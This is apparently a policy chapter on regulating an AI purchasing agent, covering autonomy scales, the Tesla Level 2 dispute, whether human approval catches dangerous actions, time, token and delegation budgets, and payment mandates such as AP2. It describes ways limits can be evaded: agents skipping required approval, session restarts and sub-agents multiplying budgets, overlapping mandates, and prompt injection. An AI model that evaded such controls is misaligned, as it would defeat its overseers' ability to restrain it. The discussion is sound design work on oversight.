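Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user. Applied to the purchasing agent, their levels look like this:

1. Operator: The buyer plans the work, and the agent helps on request. It may suggest an order but can't place one until the buyer approves.
2. Collaborator: The buyer and the agent divide the work. The buyer can edit the agent's plan directly and take over any task, such as dealing with a difficult supplier.
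3. Consultant: The agent leads and asks for advice, for example on whether fast delivery matters more than price. The buyer can request changes but may have no way to take over.
4. Approver: The agent contacts the buyer only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something that requires sign-off.
5. Observer: The agent makes every decision. The buyer can read its logs and use an emergency off-switch, but nothing else.

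Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy level as a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. A very capable model that has to ask for approval before every action still has a low autonomy level. This approach suits rules for deployers, who can't change a model's training but can usually change when it has to ask for approval.

Level 4 is too broad for a single rule, though, because it includes both an agent that asks for approval before every order and one that asks for help only at a login screen. A ban on level 5 would therefore still let the purchasing agent spend $40,000 a month without asking anyone to approve an order.

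### The same words on different scales

The DRCF, a group of UK regulators, cites Feng and colleagues in its foresight paper but names its levels after the role of the software rather than the user: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. An "operator" is a person in charge of everything on Feng and colleagues' scale but a program that completes a whole workflow on the DRCF's. Lassiter and Bent reproduce another scale, on which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. Feng and colleagues use the same two words for the user, in the opposite order.

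Safin and Balta adapt Feng's autonomy scale to use alongside their five levels of agency. Their version differs from Feng's at the top level, where theirs still lets the human observer intervene. A statute that refers to "level 5" without defining it could be read as referring to either version.

The table lists a fact that an inspector could look for at each boundary.

| Boundary | Autonomy (Feng and colleagues) | Autonomy (DRCF) | Agency (Safin and Balta) |
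|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | The agent works on tasks of its own while the user does something else | It plans several steps and uses approved tools | It runs local tools, such as a form checker |
| 2 to 3 | The user may no longer be able to take over the agent's work | It completes a workflow after one authorisation | It reads outside sources |
| 3 to 4 | It no longer asks for preferences, only for approval or help | It starts work without a prompt | It changes outside records in ways that are cheap to undo |
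| 4 to 5 | The user can't refuse an individual action | It needs no approval for high-impact decisions | It does things that are costly to undo, such as making payments |

Agency is the easiest to check, because the agent's permissions show most of it. The purchasing agent is at level 5 for agency and level 4 on Feng's scale. On the DRCF's scale, it could be an operator or a collaborator, depending on whether a falling stock count qualifies as a prompt.

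Feng and colleagues suggest that a third party, such as a government agency, issue certificates stating the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, so adding a tool would require a renewal. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It cites driving automation as proof that regulation can be based on such scales.

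### Tesla and Level 2

The driving scale, SAE International's J3016, runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no human backup in the conditions it is designed for, and a Level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could.

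California built the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 into its regulations. The regulations defined an autonomous vehicle as one with Level 3, 4 or 5 technology that could drive without a person's active control or monitoring, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. Companies testing such vehicles, including Waymo and Zoox, had to report every crash to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), as well as disengagements, in which a human driver took over from the system. Tesla, which had sold a feature called Full Self-Driving since 2016, did not report crashes or disengagements to the DMV.

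Tesla said the feature needed an attentive driver. In a 2021 memo quoted by Jin (2021), the DMV recorded Tesla's statement that the feature was "still firmly in L2". The DMV accepted this, and its director told a state senator in January 2022 that the feature fell outside the rules because it required a human operator, although the agency would "revisit" that view.

The Los Angeles Times' *The DMV said it would investigate Tesla over self-driving claims. Then, crickets* (2022) includes two objections to the view that Tesla's system wasn't autonomous. Steven Shladover, an engineer whose research group advised the DMV, said that Tesla's "design intent" was clearly autonomous driving. Bryant Walker Smith, an expert on the law of automated vehicles, pointed out that, according to SAE's own documents, a system can be autonomous even if its test cars need drivers. Waymo's test cars had drivers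 too. Federal regulators were then investigating 42 crashes involving automated driving systems, 35 of them in Teslas. This doesn't show that Tesla's system was worse, because Tesla had far more cars on the road than the firms that were testing. For the same reason, Tesla's reports would have covered the most driving, but California had exempted the company from filing them.

The DMV did pursue Tesla for using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its advertising. Tesla replied that the agency had known about the names for years and that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). In December 2025, the DMV adopted a judge's finding that both names were misleading. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) records that Tesla then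 stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences. It had already renamed the other feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Tesla sued in February 2026 to overturn the decision, which it called "factually wrong" and "legally flawed", ArcaMax reported. The suit still appears to be pending. In a separate private case, an appeals court in October threw out an order that had let Californian customers bring class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

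None of this changed Tesla's Level 2 classification. The DMV found the advertising misleading because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, and Tesla didn't have to file the reports for the same reason. An agent vendor could likewise advertise "autonomous procurement" but keep the declared autonomy level low by requiring a buyer to click "approve" on each order.

California approved new autonomous vehicle regulations in April 2026 and dropped disengagement reports. The California DMV explained in its statement of reasons that the reports had given no "meaningful safety insights" because they mixed routine and precautionary takeovers with real failures. Companies must now report certain system failures instead. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that reporting duties still vary with the type of permit and whether the vehicle requires a driver.

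A purchasing rule should require basic logging and incident reporting for any agent that can commit money, even if a person approves every order. The agent's autonomy level should determine only which additional controls apply.

### Whether approval restrains anything

Requiring approval restrains an agent only if the reviewer notices bad requests and refuses them. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output over one's own checks, makes this less likely. So do fatigue and long lists of warnings, like the one the Citigroup trader dismissed.

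Some of the best recent data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.)

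Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work, and argues that laws shouldn't require approval of every action. That may be right for programming, where a person can test the result before releasing it, but a buyer can't test a supply contract in the same way. People most often interrupted to give the agent technical context or corrections, so the higher interruption rate isn't direct evidence that they were stopping harmful actions.

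Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment that measured that more directly. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task, and partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

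People added little even as a second check. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they had no project of their own to protect. A buyer who is accountable for the money might do better. Still, a drafter can't assume that an approval requirement stops most bad orders.

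Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. This high rate doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. When the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. They may just prefer another approach, but the rejection rate suggests that they read the plans.

### Approval points for the purchasing agent

These results support requiring fewer approvals and reserving them for questions a person can judge. The DRCF also recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must ask for approval. Like the risk tiers in Singapore's case studies, the scheme below depends on whether the company can undo the action, but it also depends on the value of each order.

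| Action | What the agent may do | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Check stock, or request a quote on a fixed form | Act alone | Keep a log |
| Place an order of up to $500 that the company can cancel free of charge for 24 hours | Act alone | Keep a log and audit a sample |
| Place a cancellable order of more than $500 and up to $2,000 | Act, then notify a buyer | Have a buyer on duty who can cancel in time |
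| Place a larger order of up to $5,000, or any order the company can't cancel, such as printed boxes | Wait for the head of purchasing | Allow enough review time and test the reviewer |
| Rent property or sign an exclusive contract | Nothing | Block the action |

An email can't be unsent, but a form with fields only for the product, quantity and delivery date prevents the agent from sending an invented quote. A buyer should approve any other message to a supplier before the agent sends it. The value thresholds should apply to the total of a week's orders from one supplier, so that five $450 orders count as $2,250.

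The head of purchasing should also approve a monthly plan that compares expected use with current stock. Every later request should state how many days' supply the factory would have after the order. A reviewer has no reason to refuse a $2,400 order for standard boxes unless they can see that the factory already has 58 days' supply. Without the supply figure, approval limits the size of each order but not the total the agent buys.

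### The reviewer's workload

Suppose the company instead required approval of everything, including stock checks and quote requests, and the agent made 300 requests a day. At two minutes each:

$$300 \times 2 \text{ minutes} = 600 \text{ minutes} = 10 \text{ hours}$$

One person can't review 300 requests at two minutes each in an eight-hour day, even without breaks. To finish on time, the reviewer would have to cut each check to 96 seconds. Even at two minutes each, the reviewer would reach the fiftieth request after 100 minutes. By that point in the Anthropic experiment, people were missing about 95% of dangerous commands.

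Requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo considerably reduces the review work. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, two or three of the 300 would need approval. The share is probably higher for purchasing than for the software work that dominated the sample. But if the factory spends its usual $15,000 a month in $500 orders, reviewing all 30 for ten minutes each would take only five hours a month.

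### What a law could require of reviewers

The DRCF's paper notes that the ICO's rules require meaningful human involvement and traceable logs. A regulation could make "meaningful" testable:

> 1. An action counts as approved only if the gateway holds it until a named person approves it. Failure to reply counts as a refusal.
> 2. The deployer must record how long a proper review takes, and must not assign a reviewer more requests than they can properly review in the time set aside.
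> 3. The deployer must regularly insert test requests that the reviewer should refuse, and ensure that no test order reaches a supplier. If a reviewer approves more than four out of 20 test requests, the deployer must suspend that type of action until it has corrected the problem.
> 4. An auditor from outside the purchasing team must examine a sample of approved, refused and automatic actions.

The second paragraph limits the total workload because a minimum time per request is easy to fake. A reviewer can open the request, wait without reading it and then click "approve". The company can still exaggerate how much time it sets aside for reviews, but an auditor can compare its figures with staff rosters.

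The clause doesn't set a minimum override rate, which is the share of requests that reviewers refuse. A 3% rate could reflect a well-behaved agent or an inattentive reviewer, and a reviewer could meet a 10% quota by refusing harmless orders. California's disengagement reports for self-driving cars had a similar flaw. A sudden fall in the rate is a good reason for an audit but isn't evidence of a breach.

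Test requests avoid this problem because the company knows the right answer. If the 20 tests are independent, a reviewer who catches 90% of bad orders passes about 96% of the time, while one who catches half passes less than 1% of the time. The manufacturer may have only a few dozen real approvals in a quarter, so it would need to spread the tests over a year to keep them from making up too much of the queue.

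The auditor should also check that the agent waits for approval. Feng and colleagues propose an evaluation that first runs an agent without user help, then adds help until the agent succeeds. An auditor could borrow the first step by leaving the purchasing agent's requests unanswered for a day in a test environment. If the agent sends an order that needed approval, the company can't count that approval point as a control.

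## Setting time and computing budgets

The approval scheme lets the purchasing agent check stock and request quotes without asking anyone, even ten thousand times a day. The manufacturer could prevent that much activity by setting a budget that caps how long the agent runs, how many tool calls it makes and how many tokens its model processes. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and model providers usually charge by the token.

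A time budget is harder to write than it looks because people use "time horizon" for at least four different things, and a clock measures only one of them.

### Four meanings of "time horizon"

| Meaning | The purchasing agent | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time the agent runs | It works for 40 minutes each morning | A running-time budget |
| Length of the task in human working time | A human buyer would need three hours for the same work | The task scope |
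| How far ahead the agent plans | It stocks up for a price rise it expects in two years | A maximum stock level |
| How long the effects last | A supply contract binds the company for five years | A cap on contract length |

A limit on running time wouldn't implement the *Science* proposal on long-term planning agents, which concerns how far ahead an agent plans. An agent can sign a five-year contract in under a minute, and it can follow a two-year plan in 40-minute sessions if it saves the plan in a file.

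Clock time and human working time are especially easy to confuse because both are measured in hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses human working time. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR records how long human experts take to complete software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's success rate from the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

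METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same logic, buying packaging over 90 days is mostly a short task repeated daily, so a model with a short time horizon could do it.

Anthropic found a large gap between the two measures in practice. In January 2026, 99.9% of turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 minutes, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, was nearly five hours of human work. Anthropic also points out that faster models and helper agents shorten turns. A better agent can therefore do more work within the same limit on running time.

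### How a fixed number ages

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues) introduced the time horizon measure. The best models then had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the figure had been doubling about every seven months. If a regulator had responded by exempting every agent whose model had a time horizon below eight hours, the exemption would have covered all the models METR had measured. Within a year, METR estimated the leading model's time horizon at about 12 hours.

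In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that continues for another year, the figure will be:

$$27 \text{ hours} \times 2^{12/3.6} \approx 270 \text{ hours}$$

That is almost seven working weeks. Indexing the legal figure to the trend wouldn't have solved the problem either, because a seven-month doubling time, applied to 50 minutes in March 2025, gives only about six hours by November 2026. The newer tasks make the comparison inexact, but the formula's result would still have been far too low.

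Forecasters who follow the field closely have had the same trouble. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the longest horizon had risen from about five hours to about 12 with a model released only two and a half months after the previous leader, and the prediction already looked too conservative.

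The measurements are also too uncertain for a legal threshold. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so a court couldn't tell whether the model was above or below eight hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found the doubling time robust. But a plausible systematic error in the human task times could move the time horizon estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

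Equal multiples of time also don't mark equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Legal tiers at 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours would therefore be unevenly spaced in difficulty, even though each is ten times the one before.

Real work may also differ from the test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times the task length that OpenAI's models manage in the company's own work. For Google, the ratio is 41. A regulator can use time horizons to decide when to review a rule, but shouldn't write a time horizon into the rule.

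### Restarts with saved memory

An operator can easily comply with a limit on each session without reducing the total work its agents do. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. He explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that a short script started a new session whenever the last one ended and had no condition for stopping.

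Each session began in a fresh environment with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept progress files, including notes on failed approaches and remaining tasks, and read them at the start of each new session. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and produced 100,000 lines of code.

If all 16 agents ran around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours. A three-hour limit on sessions might have interrupted some of them, but the next session could have continued the work from the files. A two-week limit on the whole project would have worked better, though it would still have allowed 32 weeks of total running time with 16 agents working in parallel.

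A legal budget should cover the total running time of every session and agent working on the same task. The model provider often can't calculate this total. Anthropic, for example, says it can't reliably link separate requests from business customers into sessions, so the deployer or the agent platform has to be responsible for tracking it.

### The seven parts of an agent contract

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for such budgets. It begins with a system of four research agents that an engineering team deployed in late 2025. Two of the agents got stuck asking each other for clarification, and nobody noticed for eleven days. The bill was $47,000, or more than $4,000 a day, so even a loose daily cap would have ended the loop on the first day.

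An agent contract in their sense is a specification that software can enforce, and has nothing to do with a contract between companies. It has seven parts:

$$C = (I, O, S, R, T, \Phi, \Psi)$$

| Part | What it specifies | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| *I*, input | What the agent receives | Stock levels and price lists |
| *O*, output | The form and minimum quality of the result | An order with a product code, quantity and delivery date |
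| *S*, skills | The tools and abilities it may use | Read stock, request quotes, place orders |
| *R*, resources | A maximum for each resource | Tokens, tool calls, computing time |
| *T*, time | A start and a maximum duration | 90 days from the first day |
| *Φ*, success | Weighted conditions that together count as success | 60 days' supply of every box on List A |
| *Ψ*, termination | Events that end the contract, whether or not it succeeded | An exhausted budget or a cancellation |

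For each resource *i*, the amount used by time *t* must stay within the budget:

$$c_i(t) \le b_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

The condition applies to each resource separately, so an agent that has used all its tool calls can't continue by using leftover tokens. This partly solves the substitution problem that weakens any single proxy, but only for the listed resources.

The framework needs some corrections before it could become law. An agent that makes its fiftieth call out of 50 satisfies the condition above, but it also meets Ye and Tan's test for a violation, c ≥ b. Similarly, running past the deadline fits both their "violated" state and their "expired" state. A programmer can fix these overlaps in a line of code, but if they remained in a statute, they could affect whether the deployer pays a fine.

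### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

Without a rule on delegation, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens could create ten helpers, give each of them 100,000 and have 1.1 million tokens of work done. Ye and Tan require the sub-agents' budgets to sum to no more than the parent's:

$$\sum_{i} R_i \le R_{\text{parent}}$$

If helpers create their own helpers, the same rule applies at every level, so the number of agents doesn't affect the total.

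Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10–15% of the budget in reserve. With a 10% reserve and three helpers, an equal split of 100,000 tokens gives each helper 30,000. If one finishes after using 20,000, its unused 10,000 joins the 10,000 in reserve, and a helper with a harder job can draw on both.

If a drafter copies only the inequality, the agents can still exceed the budget. A parent that has already used 40,000 of its 100,000 tokens could hand out another 100,000, for a total of 140,000. Ye and Tan also state a broader condition, that the total consumption of all agents must stay within the system's budget. A legal clause can achieve this by letting the parent hand out only what remains of its budget.

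Three helpers can each work from Monday to Friday inside the same five days, so calendar time doesn't divide among them as tokens do. For deadlines, no helper's permission should outlast its parent's. Running time, however, adds up across helpers like tokens.

### What the experiments found

Ye and Tan tested their framework mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now far behind the best models. In one experiment, two agents worked on 70 coding problems. One agent wrote a program, and the other tested it and either approved it or asked for a revision.

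| | With a contract | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 50,000 | None |
| Maximum rounds | 3 | 6 |
| Average tokens used | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Average model calls | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% | 60.0% |

The contract cut token use by 90% and made it far more predictable. But the average run used only 7% of the 50,000 tokens, so the token cap can't explain most of the saving. The contracted agents also had half as many rounds and received prompts that stated how much budget was left. Since the experiment changed all of these at once, it doesn't show which mattered.

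The agents with contracts solved 37 problems, five fewer than the agents without them. Ye and Tan report that the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), so a gap this large could plausibly arise by chance. The budget may still have hurt performance, because an experiment with only 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of several percentage points.

Another experiment suggests that tight limits do lower success rates. On 50 logic puzzles, a model with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 86% for one with moderate reasoning and 90 seconds. The faster setting timed out on 26% of the puzzles, which probably accounts for most of its failures. A regulator that set one low limit for every deployer would cause many such failures.

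Ye and Tan tested the delegation rule separately on 50 research topics. An orchestrating program divided up to 100,000 tokens among agents that researched, analysed and wrote a report. Ye and Tan report no violations of the rule, but they checked the budgets the program assigned rather than the tokens each agent used. In one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it.

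An agent can exceed its token budget because the software measures how many tokens a model call used only after the call has finished. The software can block the next call, but it can't stop one very long call from going over. Telling the model its budget doesn't reliably prevent this, since models often exceed a stated budget when it is tight.

A stricter method is to reserve tokens before each call. The software can count the input and set a maximum length for the output. If the agent has used 35,000 of 40,000 tokens, a call with 4,000 tokens of input and up to 3,000 of output might take it to 42,000, so the software would refuse the call or reduce the maximum output to 1,000. This makes the budget a hard limit, as long as the provider's maximum also covers any reasoning the model does before it answers.

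Software for setting many of these limits already exists. Ye and Tan looked at eight common frameworks for building agents. All of them could cap the number of rounds and impose a timeout, but none had rules for dividing a budget among sub-agents.

### Money, risk and human attention

Agents use up more than tokens. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a September review of research on coding agents, proposes three budgets for each task: one for money and computing, one for the harm a failure could do, and one for the time people spend answering, reviewing and repairing. Under this proposal, an agent may have only as much autonomy as all three budgets allow.

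Bhati also gives a formula for choosing among plans:

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p} \left[ \mathbb{E}(V(p)) - \lambda C(p) - \mu\, \mathbb{E}(L(p)) - \nu H(p) \right]$$

Here *V* is the value of the work that passes every check, *C* is the money and computing used, *L* is the loss from failure and *H* is the human attention needed. The organisation chooses the weights λ, μ and ν.

An agent contract requires an agent to stop when it reaches its token limit, however promising its plan. Bhati's formula instead allows a sufficiently valuable plan to justify any amount of computing or review, and a company that wants more of either can lower the weight. Bhati subjects the formula to mandatory security and policy constraints, but a regulator would have to write them. The proposal is also conceptual, with no experiments to support it.

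The separate budget for attention is still worth adopting, because the purchasing agent could stay well within its token limit while sending the head of purchasing 300 requests a day. Ye and Tan's framework has no standard entry for reviewers' time, but its list of resources is open-ended, so a deployer could add one.

A risk budget is harder to enforce because logs don't record an order's expected loss. The manufacturer could instead limit a proxy, such as the number of orders the company can't cancel.

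### Why a dollar limit on computing gets looser

A cap on the computing bill is attractive because it can be checked against the invoice every deployer receives, but the same cap allows more computing whenever prices fall.

Carlini's project used about 2.14 billion tokens and cost just under $20,000, or a little over $9 per million tokens. Suppose the purchasing agent pays $10 per million and has a computing budget of $60 a month, enough for 6 million tokens. If the price falls by a fraction *r* each year, the same budget *D* buys this many million tokens after *n* years:

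$$N_n = \frac{D}{10\,(1-r)^n}$$

No one knows what *r* will be. If prices halve every year, the result is:

| Year | Price per million tokens | Tokens for $60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | 6 million |
| 1 | $5.00 | 12 million |
| 2 | $2.50 | 24 million |
| 3 | $1.25 | 48 million |

To hold the agent to 6 million tokens in year 3, the company would have to cut the budget to $7.50. Even if token prices fell by only 20% a year, $60 would buy about 11.7 million tokens by then, almost twice as many.

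A token limit avoids this but becomes outdated in another way, because a better model can do more with each token. The limit also has to suit the job, and no single legal maximum could suit every job. Bhati cites a benchmark of very long coding tasks on which attempts averaged 27.2 million tokens, thousands of times as many as Ye and Tan's agents used with a contract.

Limits on outside actions age more slowly. Ninety quote requests take up roughly as much of the suppliers' time whichever model sends them.

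### A budget clause for the purchasing agent

Because any figure in a statute would soon be out of date, the law should prescribe how deployers calculate their budgets and when they must recalculate them. For example, if a trial shows that one ordering cycle, from checking the stock to placing the order, takes 40 minutes, and a factory needs 20 cycles a month, the agent would need 800 minutes a month.

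| Resource | One cycle | 20 cycles | Budget with a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 40 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes | 20 hours |
| Tokens | 200,000 | 4 million | 6 million |
| Quote requests | 3 | 60 | 90 |

The clause could read:

> Before deployment, the deployer must set a maximum for running time, tokens, outside tool calls and staff review time in each 30-day period. It must calculate each figure from the expected needs of the task and record the calculation. All sessions, restarts, copies and helpers working on the same task count towards the same maximums, and saving, moving or deleting an agent's memory does not start a new count. A system outside the agent must enforce the maximums. Before each model call, it must reserve the most tokens the call could use, and refuse the call if the total would exceed the maximum. If the task scope permits helpers, an agent may give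 them only what remains of its own budget, and must deduct that amount from its own budget until the helper returns any unused part. No helper's permission may outlast that of the agent that created it. Unused budget does not carry over to the next period. Permission to run ends after 90 days and does not renew automatically. A named employee may renew it only after comparing what the agent used with what the task needed, and recalculating every maximum. The deployer must also recalculate the maximums before changing the model.

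The manufacturer's scope forbids helpers, so the fourth paragraph would matter only if the head of purchasing changed the scope. The clause doesn't cover what the agent must do with half-finished orders when a budget runs out, so the agent's stopping conditions should. The company should reserve 600,000 tokens, enough for three ordering cycles, so that a burst of activity early in the month doesn't leave the factory without boxes.

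Time and computing budgets would end a runaway loop, but they do little to prevent a single bad decision. If signing a warehouse lease takes an agent 5,000 tokens, the computing costs only five cents. Spending on purchases and long commitments therefore each need their own limits.

The company may learn more about the agent's ambition from the usage records than from the maximums. Once the factory has 60 days' supply, the agent should have little to do except replace the boxes the factory uses. If the agent still uses nearly 6 million tokens a month, the employee who decides on renewal should find out what it is doing with them.

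## Capping spending through payment systems

A bank or card company can refuse a payment regardless of what the purchasing agent or its deployer wants, as it already does when customers hit a limit. A token budget won't stop the agent from emptying the company's bank account in an afternoon. The gateway might, but the manufacturer runs it, and a manager in a hurry can get someone to loosen it. A bank or card company is harder to pressure.

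The weakness of capping spending this way is that payment systems receive little information about each purchase. A card payment usually shows the payee and the total, but not, for example, how much stock the buyer already has. Mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay, give outsiders more to check.

### One pair of shoes under AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases by AI agents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate, which covers the money and goes to the credential provider (the company that supplies the means of payment, such as a digital wallet). Each mandate is open while it contains only conditions and closed once it refers to a specific purchase.

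The protocol's documentation includes sample mandates for a pair of gold sneakers, women's size 9, at $199. The purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One permits a single pair of the listed shoe from one listed merchant. The other permits a payment of up to $200 to that merchant.
2. A trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary software with no AI model, shows both to the user. Once the user approves, the software signs them. They expire after one hour.
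3. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant returns a signed checkout for $199.
4. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate. Both contain a digital fingerprint of that checkout, so nobody can reuse them for a different cart.
5. The credential provider checks the amount, the payee and the link between the two open mandates. If everything passes, it releases a payment token for this purchase.
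6. The merchant checks the item, the quantity and its own name, then starts the payment. Its payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this checkout.

The fifth step would have failed if the price had risen to $201. The sixth step requires the cart to match the listed items and quantities exactly, so adding a pair of socks would have made it fail.

AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page hijacks an agent. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to check purchases. With a $200 limit, a hijacked agent might still buy a bad pair of shoes, but it couldn't spend more than $200 on them.

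In the sample, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key, so the signature is only that company's assurance that the user agreed. The protocol also allows the signature to come from a digital credential issued to the user. A regulator might require this for large sums, since the agent's provider has an interest in the sale going through.

### Amounts, budgets and recurrence

The standard constraints on a payment mandate include these five:

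| Constraint | When a payment passes | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | It is at or below the maximum, at or above any minimum, and in the right currency | $5,000 |
| Budget | Together with all earlier payments under the same mandate, it stays within the maximum | $40,000 |
| Agent recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last use, and the mandate has uses left | On demand |
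| Allowed payees | The payee is on the list | List B, the approved suppliers |
| Execution date | The date falls within a set window | The 90 days of the deployment |

The budget limits the running total of payments, as a broker's credit threshold does. If the agent has already spent $38,000 of a $40,000 budget, the payment system approves a payment of up to $2,000 and rejects anything larger.

Under AP2, a "monthly" frequency sets the minimum gap between payments but doesn't refill the budget each month. A monthly mandate with a $40,000 budget would let the agent pay once a month until the payments reached $40,000 in total. To set a limit of $40,000 per month, the manufacturer would have to sign a new on-demand mandate every 30 days.

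A legal cap should also state its unit, because the specification is unclear about units. The amount range is supposed to be a whole number of cents, but the specification's own example has a maximum of 100.50, which a program expecting cents could read as about one dollar. For the budget, it doesn't specify whether the figure is in dollars or cents.

The checkout mandate works less well for buying packaging than for buying shoes. Version 0.2 cannot spread one list of goods over several carts, and the quantity must match exactly. An agent that needs 800 boxes one week and 1,100 the next would need a new checkout mandate for each order, unless the suppliers accepted a custom constraint.

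### Overlapping mandates

Suppose the head of purchasing signs a $40,000 mandate on the first of the month and another for the same amount on the tenth because a supplier has changed. Each payment stays within its own mandate, but the agent can spend $80,000 in total.

The specification does not cover how to choose which mandate to present. The shopping agent is responsible for avoiding overlaps, and must not approve a second purchase under a single-use mandate until it has a signed rejection of the first. Credential providers and card networks "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, but are not required to. Giving the agent this responsibility is odd in a protocol that treats it as an attacker. The specification suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it, but that code is still on the agent's side. The check also wouldn't help with the two $40,000 mandates, since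 both are genuine.

Dakota, a stablecoin payments company, ran into the same problem. Customers used to have to cancel a mandate and create another to change a limit, which, according to Dakota's documentation, "silently gave the agent a fresh budget". Dakota now lets customers amend a mandate and keeps the running total of what the agent has spent. If an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 limit and the customer raises the limit to $20,000, the agent has $11,000 left.

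Running totals are also harder to build than checks on individual payments. FARIGATE, which sells a gateway that verifies AP2 mandates, records the budget and recurrence constraints as evidence but doesn't yet enforce them. A deployer could buy such a product and sign a mandate with a $40,000 budget, and the product wouldn't stop the agent from spending more.

Two other gaps matter to legislators. First, one company may play several or all of the protocol's roles, leaving no outsider to refuse anything. Second, mandates apply only where both sides support them. For example, the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared format for online shopping, activates them only if both the business and the agent's platform list the feature. A rule that relies on mandates should therefore require an independent verifier and prohibit the agent from buying where there isn't one.

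Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, and two of the alliance's working groups will continue standardising it. The working groups could close the overlap gap by changing that "MAY" to "MUST". Until they do, a regulation that required only "compliance with AP2" would leave the gap open. A regulation that cites the standard should name the version.

### Card controls and programmed wallets

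Visa and Mastercard launched their own controls in April 2025, both of which replace the card number with a token tied to an agent. Visa Intelligent Commerce lets cardholders set spending limits and conditions, and Mastercard Agent Pay requires agents to register before they can transact.

| Tool | What it can limit | Who refuses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandate | Goods, payee, amount, total and dates | Merchant and credential provider | Overlapping mandates |
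| Card network's agent token | Which agent pays, and how much | Card network or issuing bank | Little information about the goods |
| Single-use card | One payment, up to a maximum | Card issuer | Each new card brings a new allowance |
| Stablecoin wallet with programmed limits | Amount, payee and total per period | Wallet provider or the wallet's code | Often no way to reverse a payment |

A single-use card is the simplest of these and works with any merchant that takes cards. But if the agent can request cards itself, a limit on each card restrains it no better than the $5,000 order cap does.

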